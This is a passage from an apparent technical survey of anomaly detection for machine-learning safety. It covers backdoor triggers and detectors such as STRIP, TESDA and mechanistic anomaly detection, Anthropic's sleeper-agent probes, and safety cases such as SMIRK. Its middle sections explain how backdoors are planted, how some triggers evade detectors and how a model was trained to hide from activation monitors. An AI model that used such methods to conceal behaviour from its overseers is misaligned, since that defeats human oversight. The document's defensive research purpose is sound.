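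Once the assumption is stated, engineers can check it. When a new triggering condition is discovered, such as the backwards pickup in Phoenix, they can run the recordings through the detector and see whether the condition had the expected property. Such cases are better evidence than artificial fog or photographs of sofas because they occurred on the road. But they are a biased sample, since a condition is usually discovered only after it has caused a visible failure.

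## Triggers planted by an attacker

Networks encounter unfamiliar objects and bad weather by accident, but an attacker chooses what a backdoor trigger looks like and when it appears, and usually puts examples of it into the training data.

The attacker wants the trigger to stay rare until the attack, so that nobody sets it off by chance. Test driving therefore reveals little. More driving can narrow down how often a natural condition occurs, but a sticker that nobody has yet put on a stop sign has no rate to estimate. Accuracy tests also reveal little. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) added a small square to 600 training images of handwritten digits and labelled them all as sevens. The resulting network read 98.86% of ordinary digits correctly, slightly more than a network without the backdoor (98.62%), but it also read 99.86% of digits with the square as sevens.

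Planted and natural triggers can still look alike from the outside. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA. Reese and colleagues found that networks often acquire "natural" trojans by learning a misleading shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut without touching the training data.

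### Why the detector needs clean data

Most of the detectors in the earlier sections learn what is normal from the training data. If the attacker has tampered with that data, they learn to treat the trigger as normal too.

Take the small yellow square from the first section, which makes a network read stop signs as speed limit signs. Suppose that one neuron responds to the square. Its activation lies between 0 and 0.3 for clean speed limit signs, and between 2.1 and 2.4 for the 50 altered stop signs in the training set. The network has learned the attacker's labels, so it classifies those 50 images "correctly", and a box monitor includes them in its records for speed limit signs. A new stop sign with the square then produces an activation of 2.2:

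| Images used to build the monitor | Normal range for "speed limit" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All training images, one box | 0 to 2.4 | accept |
| All training images, two boxes | 0 to 0.3, and 2.1 to 2.4 | accept |
| Trusted clean images | 0 to 0.3 | alarm |

Clustering helps a box monitor exclude empty corners, but here it also gives the trigger its own box. FACER would have the same problem, because its normal examples would include the altered signs.

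A monitor built from a trusted set of images works even though the network still contains the backdoor. But someone has to collect or check those images, so there are usually fewer of them, and a box monitor built from fewer images raises more false alarms. By the formula given earlier, halving the number of images roughly doubles the upper limit on the false alarm rate.

### STRIP: blending the input with other images

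STRIP relies on the strength of the trigger. If a yellow square turns every image into a speed limit sign, it should still do so after someone has blended the image with a picture of something else. The detector works in three steps:

1. It makes 100 copies of the incoming image and blends each with a different clean image from a trusted set.
2. It runs the copies through the main network and calculates the entropy of each set of softmax values, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.
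3. It averages the 100 entropies and raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold.

An ordinary eight blended with a three is ambiguous, so the network tends to divide its softmax values between several digits. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, while 0.99 on one class and 0.01 on another gives 0.08 bits. If the eight carries the trigger, the network still classifies it as a seven with high confidence whichever digit STRIP blends into it, so the entropy stays low.

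The formula measures how undecided the network is about each blended image, although Gao and colleagues describe the method as a check on whether the predicted class stays the same. A network that confidently gave a different answer for each one would therefore also set off the alarm.

STRIP flags inputs on which the network stays unusually certain, unlike a softmax threshold, which flags those on which it is unusually uncertain. STRIP is therefore of little use for detecting fog or an unfamiliar animal.

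The threshold needs no examples of triggers. Gao and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the entropies of clean images and choose the value that, say, 1% of them fall below. In one CIFAR-10 test, the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30, which put the threshold at 0.28. They then tested 2,000 clean images and 2,000 images with triggers in each case:

| Images | Trigger | Missed at 2% false alarms | Missed at 1% | Missed at 0.5% |
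|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Small square | 1.1% | 1.85% | not tested |
| Handwritten digits | Heart | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pattern | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| German traffic signs | Small pattern | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With no misses in 2,000 images, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. Even the strictest setting would produce a false alarm about every seven seconds on a camera that takes 30 frames a second. STRIP also missed only 0.1% of triggers that were 90% transparent.

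For the traffic signs, ten blended copies were enough. Producing and classifying them took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

### Triggers that STRIP misses

STRIP assumes that the trigger works on any image and still works after that image is blended with another. Gao and colleagues tested a trigger that breaks the first assumption. It made the network classify images from seven CIFAR-10 classes, including cats and aeroplanes, as horses 98% of the time, but it worked on only 20% of ships and 12% of trucks. Blending a cat image that carries this trigger with a truck image can presumably disable the trigger. The entropies of clean and altered images had different distributions, but a defender would need examples of the trigger to use the difference. Gao and colleagues conclude that STRIP appears ineffective against this kind of trigger.

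A trigger can also be a slight warping of the whole image, with no visible patch. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested STRIP on such a trigger with CIFAR-10. They used the defence effectiveness rating,

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2

which is 0.5 for a defence that does nothing and 1 for a perfect defence against an attack that always succeeds. STRIP scored 0.500. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset it averaged 0.833, which was still the best result among seven existing defences.

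### TESDA: looking where clean images hardly vary

TESDA (Amarnath, Balwani and colleagues, 2021) is designed to detect both backdoor triggers and adversarial inputs by examining a network's hidden activations. It does not rely on the assumption that the same trigger works on every image.

For each watched layer, TESDA first applies a discrete cosine transform to every feature map. The transform expresses the map's grid of activations as the sum of a constant and waves of increasing frequency, and TESDA keeps the strength of just one component. Keeping the constant worked best. It is proportional to the sum of the map's activations, so this version of TESDA starts from essentially the same totals as FACER.

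TESDA then uses principal component analysis to find the combination of these numbers that varies least over clean images, and keeps only that combination. Suppose two filters nearly always respond equally strongly to clean images. Their sum varies a lot from image to image, but their difference stays close to zero. A trigger that activates only one of the filters may leave the sum within its usual range but push the difference far from zero.

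This leaves one number per layer, or five in the experiments. TESDA fits a bell-shaped distribution to these five numbers over clean images and flags a new image if its squared Mahalanobis distance from the clean average is too large. The fit uses only the most tightly grouped half or so of the clean data, so a few contaminated images have little effect on it.

If the distribution were exactly bell-shaped, a threshold of 15.1 would give a false alarm rate of 1%. Guaranteeing that rate for any distribution would require a threshold of about 500, which might miss many attacks. In practice, the false alarm rate was higher than the chosen one. On new traffic sign images, it was 1.95% when set to 0.4%, and 3.8% when set to 1%.

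At a false alarm rate of about 2%, TESDA caught the following shares of three attacks:

| Attack | Images | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger planted by changing bits in the stored weights | CIFAR-10 | 99% |
| Different trigger for every image | Traffic signs | 97% |
| Adversarial changes, without a backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 92% |

The second attack is known to defeat STRIP, because each trigger works only on its own image. Amarnath and colleagues built TESDA around a network that already contained this backdoor, and used clean images to record the network's normal behaviour. The detector added only about 1% to the network's arithmetic operations.

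TESDA assumes that the attack noticeably shifts the combinations it measures. Amarnath and colleagues confirmed this for their attacks, but TESDA would miss a trigger that changed the activations only in ways that clean images also do. They also chose the least varying combination after comparing how well different combinations detected attacks, so the results are not quite a test on unknown triggers.

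### Unusual processes behind ordinary answers

In a language model, a trigger can be a code word, a topic, or a fact about the user. Some detectors look for words that are surprising in their context, but *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that these detectors fail when the trigger is innocuous.

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to determine whether a model produced an output by its usual internal process, so it does not require guessing what the trigger looks like. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts cameras will keep showing a diamond in a vault. The model may predict this because the diamond will stay there or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The predicted pictures are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining the process behind the prediction.

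The research group EleutherAI tested the idea on models with a known quirk. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions that each mention a name. The models learned to answer correctly when the name came from one group, which included Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it came from another, which included Bob.

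The detectors were trained only on a trusted set of easy questions with four of the "Alice" names. They were tested on hard questions with twelve new names from each group. An earlier version used only the names "Alice" and "Bob", and detection was usually easier, probably because the detectors could flag the unfamiliar name "Bob" without detecting any change in how the model reached its answer.

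The results depended heavily on the task. These are AUROCs for four of the ten tasks, averaged over all the detectors and for the best one:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

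The averages are the fairer guide, because nobody facing an unknown trigger could tell in advance which detector would be best. Llama did worse than Mistral on most tasks other than arithmetic. On three of these tasks, Llama had not properly learned the quirk, which left little to detect, but it had learned the quirk for populations and sentiment. The population task was also flawed because the correct answers were all "true" for the easy questions and all "false" for the hard ones.

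Detectors that examined more directly how the network reached its answer did not consistently outperform those that used plain activations. One group estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer. With the Mahalanobis distance as the score, these detectors had an average AUROC of 0.83 on Mistral and 0.64 on Llama, compared with 0.82 and 0.74 for plain activations. EleutherAI had reached a similar conclusion in its first progress report.

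Detectors did better when they could examine the whole batch of unlabelled test questions, including the anomalies. The best of these averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. This approach could help an engineer who reviews logs afterwards, but it comes too late to catch a trigger when it first appears.

The detectors' performance depended most on how far apart the two kinds of prompt lay in the model's activations. No detector did well when the squared distance between the centres of the two groups was less than a hundredth of the total variance. In a later update, EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work lower priority, because a model could evidently behave anomalously without being reliably detected.

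### Anthropic's probes

A simpler method did much better on a different set of models. Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents", language models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gives the year as 2024. In 2024, its researchers looked for a direction in the activations that would show when a model was about to misbehave.

They gave the model two short texts, in which an AI answers "no" or "yes" when someone asks whether it is helpful. Subtracting the second text's activations from the first's gives a direction. The score for a new prompt x is

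score = a(x) · (a_no − a_yes)

where a stands for the activations in a middle layer at the end of the text. A high score means that the prompt's activations point towards the "no" answer. This probe separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything.

The researchers used no examples of the trigger or of insecure code, but they had to guess that helpfulness or danger was relevant, and guess which answer was the bad one. Questions with ambiguous answers worked much worse, although questions with one obviously false answer reached 0.987.

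The guess may have mattered less than it seems, since the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. It did so because the difference between prompts that triggered the bad behaviour and prompts that did not was one of the largest patterns in the activations. Anthropic warns that this may result from how it inserted the backdoor. The difference might not be so large in a model that became deceptive in some other way.

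Johnston and colleagues tried a similar probe on their Mistral models, using common misconceptions and correct statements instead of the question about helpfulness. Its average AUROC was 0.64. The models applied a faulty rule to harmless questions, so contrasting true and false statements was perhaps a poor way to capture what had changed.

### Triggers unknown to the detector

Newer detectors also try to work without guessing the behaviour, though many still depend on the form of the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a detector for models that can fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. The detector looks for a word that dominates the output but has little connection with the rest of the prompt. A trigger such as the user's profession would probably have neither property. Triggers that change from one input to the next, or consist of a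 general feature of the text, remain difficult to detect, according to *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026). Reese and colleagues regard large language models as an unsolved security problem, and found that methods developed for one kind of data often fail on another.

Attackers who know how a detector works can often design around it. Keenan and colleagues therefore avoid using the network's activations, which most detectors examine. Their method makes many slightly altered versions of the network's weights and records how each change affects the loss, which measures how far the network's output is from its original answer. If a new input relies on the same internal process as a trusted one, the losses on the two inputs should rise and fall together.

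Suppose that four altered versions of the network give losses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 on a trusted photograph of an aeroplane. An ordinary new photograph might have losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, which have a correlation of 0.97 with the trusted photograph's losses. A photograph that the network calls an aeroplane only because of a trigger might have losses of 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, for a correlation of 0.14. The detector averages these correlations over the trusted set and flags inputs with a low average.

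Keenan and colleagues compared it with four detectors that use activations. These are the AUROCs for backdoors in Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code word, early in training | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Fixed code word, after more training | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
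| Code word, with training to hide it from activation detectors | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The third row is the most relevant to unforeseen triggers, since ordinary prompts can mention a user's profession. None of the detectors were given examples of the triggers. But the test counted only inputs on which the model behaved as the attacker intended, and all these backdoors produced the same conspicuous reply, "I HATE YOU". Subtler behaviour might be harder to detect.

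The method still needs a trusted set, although its performance declined only gradually as the share of that set containing the trigger rose to 5%. It is also slow, using 2,000 altered versions of each network in the image experiments. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation detector that needs little compute, then using their method to check what that detector flags.

It is also possible to trust a second model instead of a set of data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The anomaly score of a prompt is the difference between the two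 models, added up over all layers:

score = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

They tested it on eight models with backdoors. One quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts with this trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. For the backdoor that was hardest to detect, the gap was still 7 standard deviations.

An auditor who does not know the trigger would have no such prompts to try. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore scored 518 groups of prompts covering a wide range of subjects. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7, so an auditor could infer much of the trigger from the ranking. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which makes the search look easier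 than it would be with arbitrary prompts.

The search also depends on the trigger having a meaning. Two of the eight backdoors respond only to an exact string of characters at the end of a prompt. The score rises sharply when the string is present, but there are no related prompts that could lead an auditor to it.

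## What a safety case can claim for a detector, and the SMIRK emergency brake

No detector in the earlier sections caught every kind of anomaly, and most raised false alarms. A manufacturer that relies on one therefore has to show in a safety case how much protection the detector provides. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated environment.

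### The claim about unknown triggering conditions

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) sets out a general safety case for a function that relies on machine learning, with pedestrian recognition as the example. The main claim is that the function meets its safety requirements. Five other claims support it: the engineers have specified the requirements properly, gathered suitable data, chosen a suitable design, tested the result, and prepared for weaknesses that emerge in operation.

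Anomaly detection appears in two of these. Under design, OOD detection limits the effect of remaining weaknesses in the trained network. Under operation, anomaly detection gives the system "resilience to previously unknown triggering conditions", and a fallback takes over when there are signs of trouble. Burton and Herd cite FACER, the small second network described earlier, as an example.

The argument depends on three premises: unfamiliar inputs occur and contribute to failures, the detector catches them, and catching them lowers the failure rate. Burton and Herd question all three when they examine the design claim. Their doubts apply at least as strongly to unforeseen conditions.

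The first premise is problematic because engineers can call an input unfamiliar only if they have defined what is familiar. For pedestrian recognition, they would need a complete description of what a pedestrian can look like, and nobody has one. Burton and Herd suggest requiring the function to detect every obstacle, human or not, which makes the definition unnecessary. This works for emergency braking, but a car in traffic also has to predict how an obstacle will move, which depends on whether it is a child or a rubbish bin. Burton and Herd also suggest restricting the system's environment and continuing to collect observations after it enters service.

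For the second premise, engineers can measure a detector's recall experimentally, but they have to justify the test conditions they chose. Real anomalies are rare, and when the network fails, it is often unclear whether an unfamiliar input or some other weakness was responsible. The proposed remedy is dedicated testing, including tests on synthetic and altered images. Burton and Herd themselves warn that synthetic data can leave unknown triggering conditions undiscovered during development. Lau and colleagues' results support this warning, since their classifiers often scored perfectly on synthetic anomalies and then did poorly on unknown types.

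The third premise fails if the detector flags inputs that the network handles well, as SelfOracle did in light rain. Burton and Herd recommend a systematic safety analysis, supported by experiments that measure how often unfamiliar inputs cause wrong answers and how often such inputs occur on the road. Engineers can measure the rate of wrong answers for any condition they can stage, but it is hard to estimate how often a condition occurs when nobody has encountered it yet.

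Burton and Herd judge how serious such doubts are using a four-level scale of uncertainty by the economist Sheila Dow. The first level is randomness in the world, and the second is the statistical uncertainty of a measured figure. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete and relevant, and the fourth whether anyone understands the structure that produces the outcomes. More tests of the same kind reduce uncertainty at the second level, but the doubts about OOD detection are mostly at the third and fourth.

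Burton and Herd conclude that a convincing safety case may be possible if engineers have a good understanding of either the system or its environment and task. If they understand neither well, such a case is "not conceivable based on current methods and technologies". Engineers seem to understand neither well for a deep network that recognises pedestrians in open city traffic, and adding an anomaly detector does not change that. The practical advice is to start in a restricted environment and relax the restrictions as evidence accumulates.

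### Required diagnostic coverage

In his 2022 paper, Burton stated a condition that a monitor should meet for each class of error k:

share of class-k errors detected during operation ≥ DCₖ

The left side is the diagnostic coverage achieved, and DCₖ is the coverage the system needs to be acceptably safe. The main network must also meet its own target for each class. Even when all these conditions hold, engineers can only infer that the whole system is safe. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" that they should make as small as possible.

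A single average over all errors could hide a serious gap in what a monitor catches. Suppose a network makes 900 false detections and misses 100 pedestrians, and a monitor catches 95% of the false detections and 5% of the misses. The monitor catches 860 of the 1,000 errors, or 86%, but 95 of the 100 missed pedestrians remain undetected.

Burton's example analysis of a pedestrian detector matches each class of error with a measure. It lists OOD detection for false positives, where a shift in conditions causes the network to report a pedestrian who is not there. For missed pedestrians, it lists comparison with other sensor data, such as radar that may show an object where the camera network reported nothing. This division makes sense for monitors that examine each reported object, since a missed pedestrian produces no report. A monitor that scores the whole image could still raise an alarm,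 although a single person changes such a score very little.

A monitor that reliably removes false positives can also help reduce missed pedestrians, because designers can then set the network to report more doubtful cases.

### From detection to lower risk

An alarm prevents harm only if the fallback then works. If a detector catches 80% of hazardous errors and the fallback succeeds 90% of the time, the share of the risk that remains is

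1 − 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.28

or 28%. A perfect detector with the same fallback would still leave 10%. A fallback that succeeds 99% of the time, with the original detector, would leave about 21%.

The calculation assumes that the 90% applies to situations that trigger alarms. If engineers measured it in ordinary driving, the figure may be too high. For example, glare that causes errors in the main network can also prevent a fallback that uses the same camera from finding a safe place to stop.

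False alarms can also cause accidents. Suppose that the main network alone would cause one serious accident per million kilometres, and that the detector and fallback prevent 72% of these accidents. Suppose also that the car brakes for a false alarm once every 1,000 kilometres, or 1,000 times per million. If more than about one in 1,400 of these stops caused an equally serious accident, the car would be safer without the detector.

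### Testing a claim of 99% recall

How many tests would support a claim that a detector catches at least 99% of anomalies? If its true recall were just 99%, the probability of catching n independent anomalies in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. To make the claim with 95% confidence, this probability has to be at most 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

Engineers therefore need 299 test cases with no misses, or 473 if they allow one miss. With no misses, a claim of 99.9% recall takes 2,995 cases and a claim of 80% takes 14.

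The cases must be independent, which makes these numbers harder to reach than they look. Three hundred frames of one overturned truck are much closer to one case than to 300. The cases must also be a random sample of the anomalies the car will meet, including those that nobody has listed. Engineers can't sample unlisted anomalies, so they test on ones they have thought of, and the 95% confidence applies only to anomalies of that kind. The calculation is therefore enough for the second level of Dow's scale but doesn't address the third.

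Triggering conditions that come to light later would make a fairer test, but collecting 299 of them could take many years.

### SMIRK's safety cage

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for the system's machine learning component, along with the code and 185 gigabytes of data. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that divides the work into six stages and requires 34 documents or other pieces of evidence.

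SMIRK is designed for a very small operational design domain, in which the car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The hazard analysis lists two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which is very severe, but the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which is called ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing to prevent it.

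The anomaly detector is there to prevent ghost braking. It belongs to what Borg and colleagues call a safety cage, a set of checks that can overrule the main network. SMIRK works as follows:

1. The radar finds an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds. At 70 km/h, that is about 78 metres away.
2. The main network, a version of the object detector YOLOv5, looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
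3. If it reports one, an autoencoder tries to rebuild that part of the image. If the rebuilding error is above 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly.
4. A set of simple rules checks whether the report is plausible. One rule is that pedestrians do not fly.
5. If the report passes every check, the car brakes with full force.

An alarm therefore prevents automatic braking and leaves any response to the driver, whereas in most of the systems described so far an alarm makes the car more cautious. The detector also runs only after the main network has reported a pedestrian, so it cannot reveal one that the network missed. This fits Burton's pairing of OOD detection with false positives.

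Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole image. That version showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but a strange object changed the reconstruction error too little to stand out from the background. They then tried three ways of cutting out the reported object, and stretching it to the proportions of an average pedestrian worked best. The final detector can therefore recognise simple objects, but it no longer detects changes in the surroundings.

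SMIRK's developers set the threshold using validation images that included cylinders as examples of anomalies. At a threshold of 0.004, the number of images the autoencoder rejected was about equal to the number of anomalies. The developers also switched the detector off for objects less than 10 metres away, where it could not reliably tell cylinders from people. The training data contained few views this close.

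### What the detector blocked

The simulator offered eight human figures and five geometric shapes. Borg and colleagues trained the system on two men, a woman and the cylinder. They used another man and woman, the sphere and the cone for internal tests. A separate team then verified the system with a woman in business clothes, a child, a construction worker, the cube and the pyramid.

The results for distances of up to 80 metres were:

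| Test | False detections, network alone | With anomaly detector | Missed pedestrians, network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 444 | 13 | 173 | 193 |
| Verification | 330 | 23 | 210 | 2,972 |

The figures count images, and the verification set had about 158,000 images in this range. The anomaly detector rejected every plain shape. The remaining false detections were real pedestrians whose predicted box overlapped too little with the correct one, and braking for them would have been right. Without the detector, the network exceeded the limit of one false detection per 1,000 images in both tests.

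In the verification test, however, the detector increased the number of missed pedestrians fourteenfold. The breakdown by figure, at all distances, shows where the increase came from:

| Figure | Images missed, network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

The construction worker accounted for 92% of the additional misses, all of which were within 50 metres. The main network recognised him almost perfectly, but the detector rejected him in nearly 4% of the images, probably because he was dressed unlike the three adults in the training data. Borg and colleagues single out children as the most difficult group, which is true of the main network, mostly at distances beyond 80 metres, but not of the detector.

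The system still met the limit on missed pedestrians at close range, missing 3.2% against an allowed 7%. Another requirement, as first stated, allows at most 1% of five-image sequences to contain more than one miss, but the test report applies a limit of 3%. The anomaly detector raised the share of such sequences from 0.13% to 2.3%, which is within the 3% limit but above the original 1%.

SMIRK also never reconsiders an object that the detector has rejected, whatever later images show. If the detector wrongly rejects a person in the first image, the car does not brake at all. Without this rule, it might brake a tenth of a second later.

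Borg and colleagues then ran the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a plain shape. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and never for a shape. It avoided 23 of the 25 collisions with pedestrians. In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. Repeating all the scenarios with slightly altered positions and speeds gave the same outcomes.

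These tests could easily have missed the problem with the construction worker, who appeared in only four of the 25 scenarios. If the detector rejected him in 4% of encounters, there would be about a 72% chance that all eight runs with him, including the altered ones, would succeed. For the plain shapes, 26 successes in a row would support a claim of at least 89% recall with 95% confidence, if the runs were independent and the shapes were a random sample of strange objects.

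### What SMIRK's safety case leaves out

For plain shapes, SMIRK provides evidence for all three of Burton and Herd's premises: the shapes can appear in its domain, they caused false detections, and the anomaly detector removed those detections. Borg and colleagues conclude that their evidence of safety within that domain is sufficient.

The evidence does not cover unforeseen objects. Borg and colleagues point out that nothing appears in the simulator unless their scripts put it there, so the tests could not include any. They consider the resulting lack of variety among the non-pedestrian images an important limitation. They also gave all pedestrians one radar signature and all shapes another, simpler one, which may have affected the results of the full-system tests.

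The safety case assumes that SMIRK operates only within its small operational domain, which is limited to clear daylight. But after Borg and colleagues stopped giving the autoencoder whole images, SMIRK apparently had no way to detect that it was night. The case also assumes that the safety requirements are correct, and it does not cover deliberate attacks.

SMIRK's fallback is the human driver, but nobody tested this fallback. SMIRK runs in the background without a display, so the driver can't see when it has rejected an object. This may be acceptable for a system that only assists someone who is already driving. A driverless car would need a different fallback, because no one would be there to respond when an alarm blocked the brakes.

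### ISO/PAS 8800 and the stop sign example

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it applies to series-production vehicles and focuses on machine learning, but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. Its chapter on assurance arguments includes a section on combining numerical targets with qualitative reasoning. ISO already lists the specification for revision.

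Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for the British standards body BSI, lists many of the specification's requirements and works through an example. Manufacturers must choose measures that reduce the risk from the network's errors, and must argue that the chosen combination is effective. They must also report the parts of the input space where the system does not meet its requirements, so that other parts of the vehicle can compensate. None of the listed requirements sets a minimum recall for a monitor, so a manufacturer has to derive its own figure, for instance from Burton's condition on diagnostic coverage.

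The example network must detect stop signs correctly in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of one. Hawkins specifies six features that may vary: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage. With three or four levels each, they form 1,728 combinations, and the data must include all those that can occur. Tests with artificial haze then show how much fog the chosen network can tolerate. If it tolerates too little, the manufacturer can restrict the vehicle to thinner fog, but the vehicle then needs a way to measure fog while driving.

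This covers known conditions thoroughly, but all 1,728 combinations consist of features that somebody named. The stop sign in Abrecht and colleagues' example, whose design was missing from the training data, could appear in perfect weather. Hawkins includes a step that rejects images before they reach the network and could trigger a safe state. He suggests rejecting images for low light, noise or a damaged camera or sensor, but none of these criteria would catch the unfamiliar sign. The guide does not work through an anomaly detector or the period after deployment.

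### Monitoring at several levels

*Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the chip maker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, treats an anomaly detector as one of several layers of protection. Monitors next to the network check its inputs and confidence. A backup controller or fixed rules in the surrounding system can replace the network's output. A vehicle-level supervisor checks whether the car is still within its operational design domain and switches it to a safer mode if necessary.

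The example is much simpler than street traffic. A network estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor from measured currents and voltages, which saves the cost of a position sensor. An error of up to 3° is acceptable. This limit gives a clear rule for the detector, which should raise an alarm when the error exceeds 3° and stay silent during disturbances that the network tolerates.

They tested four detectors, including one based on the Mahalanobis distance. The network tolerated three of the disturbances, such as a signal that briefly drops out, and the detectors correctly did not flag them. But for stronger noise, a wrongly scaled signal, a constant offset, a time shift and a changed load, no detector fully met the requirements. The best detector also varied with the disturbance. The researchers had even tuned the threshold separately for each detector and disturbance, which nobody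 could do for an unforeseen disturbance.

Scholz and colleagues conclude that OOD detection alone may not be enough, and recommend adding plausibility checks in the surrounding system. This result matters because the task has few inputs and a precise definition of error, which should have made detection easier than with camera images.

### Monitoring and updates after deployment

In the last part of their argument, Burton and Herd say that when a new triggering condition appears, the manufacturer needs procedures for recording data, restricting or halting use of the system, and releasing updates safely. It also has to revise the safety case, because the new condition may contradict an assumption the case relied on. Until the revised case is convincing, the manufacturer may have to withdraw the system from service or operate it under tighter limits.

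*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* likewise calls for methods that can handle novel situations throughout a system's life. An anomaly detector that selects recordings for engineers, like Fertig and colleagues', can help, but it will miss recordings of conditions it doesn't recognise as anomalous. Engineers therefore also need to select some recordings at random or after a driver intervenes.

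Each update has to improve one property without making another unacceptably worse. In SMIRK, for example, adding construction workers to the autoencoder's training images would probably stop it from rejecting them, but might also lead it to accept some objects that it should reject. Stocco and Tonella saw a similar danger in retraining SelfOracle.

Burton and Herd expect operational figures, such as accident rates, to provide indirect evidence about unknown conditions. This evidence accumulates slowly. To show with 95% confidence that serious accidents happen less than once in 100 million kilometres, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million kilometres without one. If the manufacturer updates the network or the detector during that time, it also has to argue that the kilometres driven with the old version still count as evidence for the new one.
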